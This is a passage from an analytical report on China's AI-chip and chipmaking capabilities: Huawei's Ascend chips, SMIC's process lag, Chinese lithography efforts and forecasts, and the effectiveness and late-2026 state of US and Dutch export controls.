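Huawei describes the memory in both versions of the 950 as its own, but Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR uses true HBM, because a photograph said to show the chip has the memory too far from the processor dies. Huawei designed the 950PR, with its slower memory, for the first stage of answering a chatbot question, when the processor reads the whole text at once and has to do a lot of arithmetic. In the second stage, the processor writes the answer piece by piece and has to fetch the model's data from memory repeatedly. Huawei keeps the scarce HBM for the 950DT.

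China now makes some high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of its own, though the supply is small and about two generations behind the best, so the mid-2025 judgment by Chang and colleagues that it had none is out of date. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling are especially uncertain because it derives them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

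### Huawei's newest AI chips and their software

Huawei's 950DT is only just reaching customers. The first cluster built with it began operating in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Its rated arithmetic speed is about half that of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, and its memory bandwidth is similar. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT in the low-precision arithmetic that AI models increasingly use. But if a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

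Huawei makes up for some of the difference by linking more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 combines 384 of the 910C processors. According to SemiAnalysis figures MERICS cited in 2025, it delivers about twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but uses four times the electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's entire 2026 production provides less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

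Even these figures probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, because they describe what a chip could do if its circuits were always busy. Software has to divide the work among thousands of circuits and deliver the data on time, or the circuits sit idle. The companies that train the largest models have spent years helping to correct Nvidia's platform for this, CUDA, and developers have written most AI models for it. Chang and colleagues report that Huawei's alternative, CANN, crashes often, and that developers may have to change a model substantially before it runs on the next Ascend chip. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

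Software can make a large difference to how fast a system runs AI models. In one test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia system produced nearly five times as much text per second with one program for running models as with another. Huawei could therefore gain a lot from better software, even without better fabs. It has released much of CANN as open source, and the 950 supports the style of programming on which CUDA is based. Chinese AI companies that can't get enough Nvidia chips have good reason to help find CANN's faults. Epoch AI still places CANN years behind CUDA.

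### How many years behind?

MERICS suggests on its semiconductor page that SMIC lags TSMC by "roughly five years". The figure rests on one comparison, between TSMC's first 7 nm chips in 2018 and SMIC's 7 nm Kirin 9000S in 2023. (The page's timeline misdates the Kirin to September 2024.) But the Kirin wasn't SMIC's first 7 nm chip. SemiAnalysis had reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping chips made with N+1, the first version of its 7 nm process, which makes the gap about four years.

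Either number describes only how long SMIC took to repeat one step. TSMC went on to 5 nm in 2020, 3 nm in 2022 and 2 nm in late 2025. The same calculation for later steps gives a less favourable picture:

| Level reached | TSMC | SMIC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 7 nm chips | 2018 | 2022 (N+1) or 2023 (N+2) | 4 to 5 years |
| Density of TSMC's N6 | 2020 | 2025 (N+3) | About 5 years |
| Density of TSMC's 5 nm | 2020 | Perhaps 2028 (N+4) | About 8 years |

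The last row is a forecast for N+4, a future process that Ahmad and Wagner estimate could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will probably use N+4 for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. A phone chip might use it sooner. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to be harder than N+3 was, because each further step needs more quadruple patterning.

Other estimates of China's lag use different measures. Epoch AI puts Huawei's AI chips three to four years behind Nvidia's in performance and expects the gap to last until at least 2030. Tim Rühlig of the EU Institute for Security Studies told DW that China may need "a decade or so" to catch up. In phones, the investment research firm Bernstein puts Huawei about three years behind Apple, down from four.

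Bernstein was judging the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched in September 2026. The chip has two stacked dies instead of finer transistors, a method Huawei calls LogicFolding. According to 凤凰网's *华为首款"韬定律逻辑折叠"芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), one die does the computing and the other holds fast memory. An analyst who studied photographs of the dies concluded that SMIC had made the computing die on N+3 and the memory die on the older N+2. Huawei reports an effective density of 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the previous chip. But it counts both layers against the area of one, so the figure can't be compared with TSMC's figures for a single layer.

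Stacking is a sensible choice for China because it relies on packaging, and YMTC already bonds layers in a similar way for flash memory. Stacking is much harder for AI processors. If 70 percent of small phone dies work, about half of randomly matched pairs will have two good dies. For dies of 800 square millimetres with the same density of defects, Epoch AI estimates the share at around 1 percent. Large AI chips also produce far more heat. Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend processor until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to ship stacked chips made on a much more advanced process.

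## Dependence on foreign machines and the dispute over export controls

SMIC made its 7 nm chips on foreign machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes the chips to DUV equipment that Chinese companies had bought from ASML and stockpiled before the restrictions took effect. Hmaidi calls lithography a key chokepoint, and Chang and colleagues write that foreign controls on equipment particularly hamper Chinese chipmaking.

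A fab can't run if one type of machine is missing, so a self-sufficient China would have to make all of them. Sales figures overstate how close it is to doing so. In 2025 MERICS put the Chinese share of the etching market at 11 percent, but added that the Chinese machines often couldn't replace foreign ones. A machine that etches shallow trenches for a mature chip may be useless for the deep, narrow holes in flash memory. Even when two machines can do the same job, engineers have to retune the process and test the chips again before switching.

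More Chinese fabs now accept that cost because they can't count on foreign supply. Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning machines have had unusually high sales, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a 2026 study by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Chinese lithography machines are much further behind.

### Chinese lithography machines

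In her 2024 brief, Hmaidi writes that in 2003 officials put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) in charge of developing lithography. SMEE had built a network of state-owned and private suppliers, but she judged its products roughly on a par with 20-year-old technology. Its machines could make chips at the 90 nm node. It had been promising a DUV machine for 28 nm chips since 2018, and reports in late 2023 that it had succeeded were unconfirmed.

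If anything, this account overstated SMEE's progress. The company built a prototype of its 90 nm machine in 2011 but has sold almost none, according to the AI Futures Project. Its only steady sales were of i-line machines, an older type that uses 365 nm light, and CSIS puts its share of that market at 4 percent. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no manufacturer had dared to switch on a Chinese-made lithography machine in its fab. The evidence for the 28 nm machine still consists mostly of rumours.

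Hmaidi thought Huawei was becoming the coordinator of a separate lithography supply chain. Its investment arm bought a stake in a light-source maker in 2021, and Huawei registered a patent for an EUV light source a year later. It also had close ties to SiCarrier and Zetop, which she described as developers of light sources. Later events support her assessment. SiCarrier turned out to make many kinds of equipment, and its subsidiary Yuliangsheng seems to have overtaken SMEE.

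The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 SMIC was testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng. MERICS says the machine uses multiple patterning to produce 7 nm chips, while the AI Futures Project classes it as a 28 nm machine. Both may be correct, since ASML's DUV machines also need multiple patterning to reach 7 nm. But the AI Futures Project expects even the version planned for 2027 to resemble a model ASML shipped in 2009, which was some way from making 7 nm chips in volume.

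Three months later, Reuters reported that a government project with extensive help from Huawei had produced an EUV prototype. Engineers had built it partly from second-hand ASML components, and about 100 recent graduates were working to copy foreign parts. People on the project said the prototype would have been nearly impossible to build without former ASML employees. The machine produced EUV light but no working chips. The trade journalist van Gerven (2025), in *China's EUV "breakthrough"?*, objected that hundreds of laboratories could produce such light if they tried. He noted that Reuters gave no details of the optics, the masks or the stages that move the wafer. Salvaged parts are also a poor basis for a production line. ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else, and the optics come from a Zeiss subsidiary that works only for ASML.

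The most recent step came in July 2026, when Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company, reportedly began making immersion DUV machines on a small scale. Sterling reports in the Reuters article *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that the company plans to make five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML shipped 131 in 2025. MERICS notes that the machine would be four generations behind ASML's. ASML's shares still fell about 10 percent in two days. Sterling doesn't connect Aishengna with Huawei, and if the two are independent, Huawei coordinates only part of Chinese lithography.

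### From a prototype to volume production

These machines are at different stages of development, though news reports often treat them as equivalent. A prototype shows that part of the design works, such as the light source. In a trial, a fab runs real wafers through the machine while engineers from the chipmaker and the toolmaker look for the causes of defects and stoppages. Volume production begins when the fab can sell the chips and the machine runs fast and reliably enough to justify keeping it on the line. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006 and a full prototype in 2010, but chipmakers only began commercial production with EUV in 2019.

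China's EUV machine is a prototype, and SMIC tested the Yuliangsheng machine on a trial basis. Aishengna has reportedly begun producing machines, but that doesn't mean any fab is using them to make chips.

Would 20 machines a year make a difference? In 2023 Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, estimated that an ASML machine of the kind SMIC uses could expose about 165 wafer layers an hour, and that a 7 nm wafer needed at most 60 such exposures. Fifteen machines running without a break could then process

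165 × 24 × 30 × 15 / 60 ≈ 30,000 wafers a month

At the same speed, 20 machines could process about 40,000. At half that speed, they could process about 20,000, as much as SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to add in 2027. Even slow machines could therefore matter to SMIC if they print accurately enough for 7 nm, which nobody has yet shown.

### Materials

Hmaidi has written little about materials, although fabs need a constant supply of them. China's largest known gap is in photoresist. According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese producers have less than 1 percent of the market for the types used in DUV machines and have barely begun research on photoresist for EUV. Even with a Chinese EUV machine, a fab that needed Japanese photoresist would still be exposed to export controls.

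Patel and colleagues listed photoresist, masks and the blank plates used to make masks among the goods that the United States and its allies could withhold to stop Chinese chipmaking. A ban on these supplies could hurt sooner than a ban on new machines, because a fab can run an old machine for years but uses up photoresist with every wafer and can't store it for long.

### Forecasts for Chinese lithography

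Hmaidi's brief gives no date by which China might have its own advanced machines. Others have tried to estimate one, but they often define success in different ways.

| Made in | Source | Forecast or plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ASML's chief executive | China is 10 to 15 years behind |
| September 2025 | Sources of the Financial Times | Mass production of Yuliangsheng's 28 nm machine in 2027 at the earliest |
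| March 2026 | Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis | Fully Chinese DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030 |
| 2026 | AI Futures Project | Large-scale production of 7 nm chips on Chinese DUV machines around 2035, and of 5 nm chips on Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s |

Patel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's could both come true. For 13 years, ASML had machines that could be called pre-commercial, so China might have a pre-commercial EUV machine in 2030 but not use it to make chips for sale until much later.

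The AI Futures Project derives its dates from ASML's history. It judges that Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight more years to ship a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC began selling 7 nm chips three years after that. Adding eight and 11 years to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. For EUV, the Project compares the Chinese prototype with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, so the same method gives 2037 to 2039. A second method, counting from the start of each country's industrial effort, gives wider ranges of 2032 to 2038 for DUV and 2038 to 2044 for EUV.

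ASML's history alone is weak evidence, and China has advantages that ASML lacked. Its engineers know which approaches worked, so they don't have to repeat steps such as ASML's trial of xenon in its light source before it settled on tin. Chinese teams can also hire former ASML staff, steal trade secrets, spend state money without waiting for a business case, and use AI for software and simulation. But ASML could rely on suppliers that already led the world in optics and lasers, and it developed EUV alongside TSMC, Intel and Samsung. SMIC has less experience, and poor yields make it harder to tell whether a fault comes from the new machine or from another step.

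Chinese specialists have set fairly modest goals. Prominent academics, together with executives of the equipment maker Naura and of YMTC, recently proposed stable production at 14 nm and a first trial of an all-Chinese 7 nm line. Officials were then working out policies for the five-year plan that runs to 2030. The AI Futures Project finds these goals consistent with large-scale 7 nm production in the early 2030s, the early end of its forecast range.

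### Do the controls work?

Chang and colleagues conclude that the controls constrain Chinese manufacturing but are "not perfect firewalls". DeepSeek said it had trained its R1 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which it could buy legally until October 2023, and it reportedly also had 10,000 older A100s. Other companies used stockpiles, rented chips in foreign data centres or bought smuggled ones. In February 2025 Hmaidi and Chang called the results of the earlier controls mixed, because Chinese companies could order chips and machines through unlisted firms and third countries. In a 2024 brief, Hmaidi counts the secrecy that the Entity List encourages as a further drawback.

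In late 2024, a die made by TSMC was found inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, which SMIC was supposed to make, and analysts drew opposite lessons from the discovery. Huawei had allegedly ordered the dies through another Chinese company that was not under restrictions. In a comment that December, MERICS interpreted the discovery as a sign that the controls were having their intended effect, since it exposed China's struggle to make such chips itself. Wendy Chang, the only analyst quoted in the comment, instead emphasized that "significant loopholes" remained. Hmaidi isn't named in the comment, but the July 2025 report she co-wrote took the affair as a hint that SMIC's chips were fewer and worse than outsiders had believed.

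The case supports both conclusions. Huawei is unlikely to have taken the risk if SMIC could have supplied enough good dies. But the controls were supposed to keep TSMC's dies away from Huawei, and they failed to do so.

Patel and colleagues had already declared the controls a failure in September 2023, shortly after Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro. They argued that most machines for 7 nm production could also plausibly be used on a 28 nm line, so SMIC could order them for 28 nm and use them for 7 nm. ASML could still sell China the lithography machines that TSMC had used to make its own 7 nm chips. Patel and colleagues predicted that SMIC would be able to make 30,000 advanced wafers a month and that Huawei would have a true 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026.

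Judging by SemiAnalysis's later estimates of SMIC's capacity, they were right about the volume, but so far they have been wrong about 5 nm. They expected SMIC's N+3 process to fit more than 130 million transistors into a square millimetre, considerably more than Ahmad and Wagner later estimated for the finished process. They were also judging weaker controls than those that followed in October 2023 and December 2024. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) identifies similar gaps, including smuggling, poor oversight of TSMC and updates so slow that Chinese companies had time to stockpile, but it recommends improving the controls rather than abandoning them.

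Other critics think even well-enforced controls would backfire. The think tank CEPA argued in 2025 that US controls had hurt American exporters, sped up Chinese innovation and invited retaliation over critical minerals. Sanne van der Lugt of the Leiden Asia Center told Reuters that the controls had "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography".

SMEE's history supports van der Lugt. The Chinese government had backed the company since the early 2000s, long before the controls, but chipmakers could buy better machines from ASML and had no reason to help SMEE improve its own. The controls' effect on SMIC and other customers may matter more than the strengthening of Beijing's resolve that Chang and colleagues emphasise. A chipmaker that fears losing ASML's machines or repair service has a reason to put up with a bad Chinese machine while the manufacturer improves it.

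Any overall verdict on the export controls is partly a guess, because nobody can know how China would have developed without them. The controls have probably delayed China's advanced production by several years, since even a determined effort seems unlikely to replace ASML's machines before the 2030s. They have also brought Chinese equipment makers customers that they would otherwise have struggled to win.

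### The rules in December 2026

US policy on AI chips has changed direction several times since Trump returned to office. In April 2025 his administration imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and three months later it allowed sales again. In January 2026 it approved exports of the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20. Beijing let Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent order about 400,000 H200s, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. In that paper, Chang calls the decision a "reality check" for China's chip ambitions.

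In July, a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August. The United States allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but buyers had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff (Technopolis News, 2026, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*).

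On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, after sales of $2.4 billion in the latest quarter. According to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, the company stopped them despite having US approval and left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast.

Two days later a US rule on remote access took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), says that it should stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on physical shipments. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

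- Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s.
- Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for customers headquartered in the United States.
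- Foundries and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an unapproved designer's advanced chip is not a restricted AI chip. This could make it harder to repeat Huawei's alleged route to TSMC.

The rule also formally rescinds most of the worldwide quota system that Hmaidi and Chang analysed in February 2025. They had expected Trump to keep the quotas, but his administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce them. However, they were right to single out foreign cloud services as an easy way around the controls.

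The Dutch government still keeps EUV machines and ASML's best immersion DUV models out of China. Some Chinese fabs can buy an older immersion model, the NXT:1980Di, which can produce 7 nm chips with multiple patterning. ASML expected about €9 billion, or 20 percent of its revenue, to come from China in 2026.

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would close much of this gap. It would cover immersion DUV machines and support for those already in China, and would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). The Dutch prime minister called the bill "extremely unwise", which the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online reported with evident approval in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). On 5 December, supporters of the act were still trying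 to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to 葉 (2026) in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

Arcesati and Hmaidi had anticipated such a conflict in their chapter of MERICS's *Staying focused* (2025). They expected US policy to become more erratic and Washington to negotiate less with its allies, who might have to accept decisions already made. They considered Europe vulnerable because it had no export-control strategy of its own. They also thought Trump was unlikely to weaken the existing controls significantly, but the H200 approval contradicts that prediction.

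### How others have used Hmaidi's work

That chapter was part of a report for the 2025 Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders and security officials. The University of California's repository lists the Huawei brief as peer reviewed. In 2024, the news service Table.Media published *Antonia Hmaidi on China's tech controls*, an interview about China's own export controls. Its headline quotes her as saying that Europe "has been too passive". These examples are evidence that policymakers and journalists have had access to her work, but not that any government changed course because of it.

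Chang and colleagues cite the brief, but their report isn't independent support because Hmaidi co-wrote it. The outside estimates of Chinese lithography are not responses to her brief. Patel and colleagues published their assessment of the controls seven months before it appeared, and the AI Futures Project doesn't mention her. Its description of Huawei as the possible centre of several lithography projects is still useful support for her argument, because it draws mainly on reporting from 2025.
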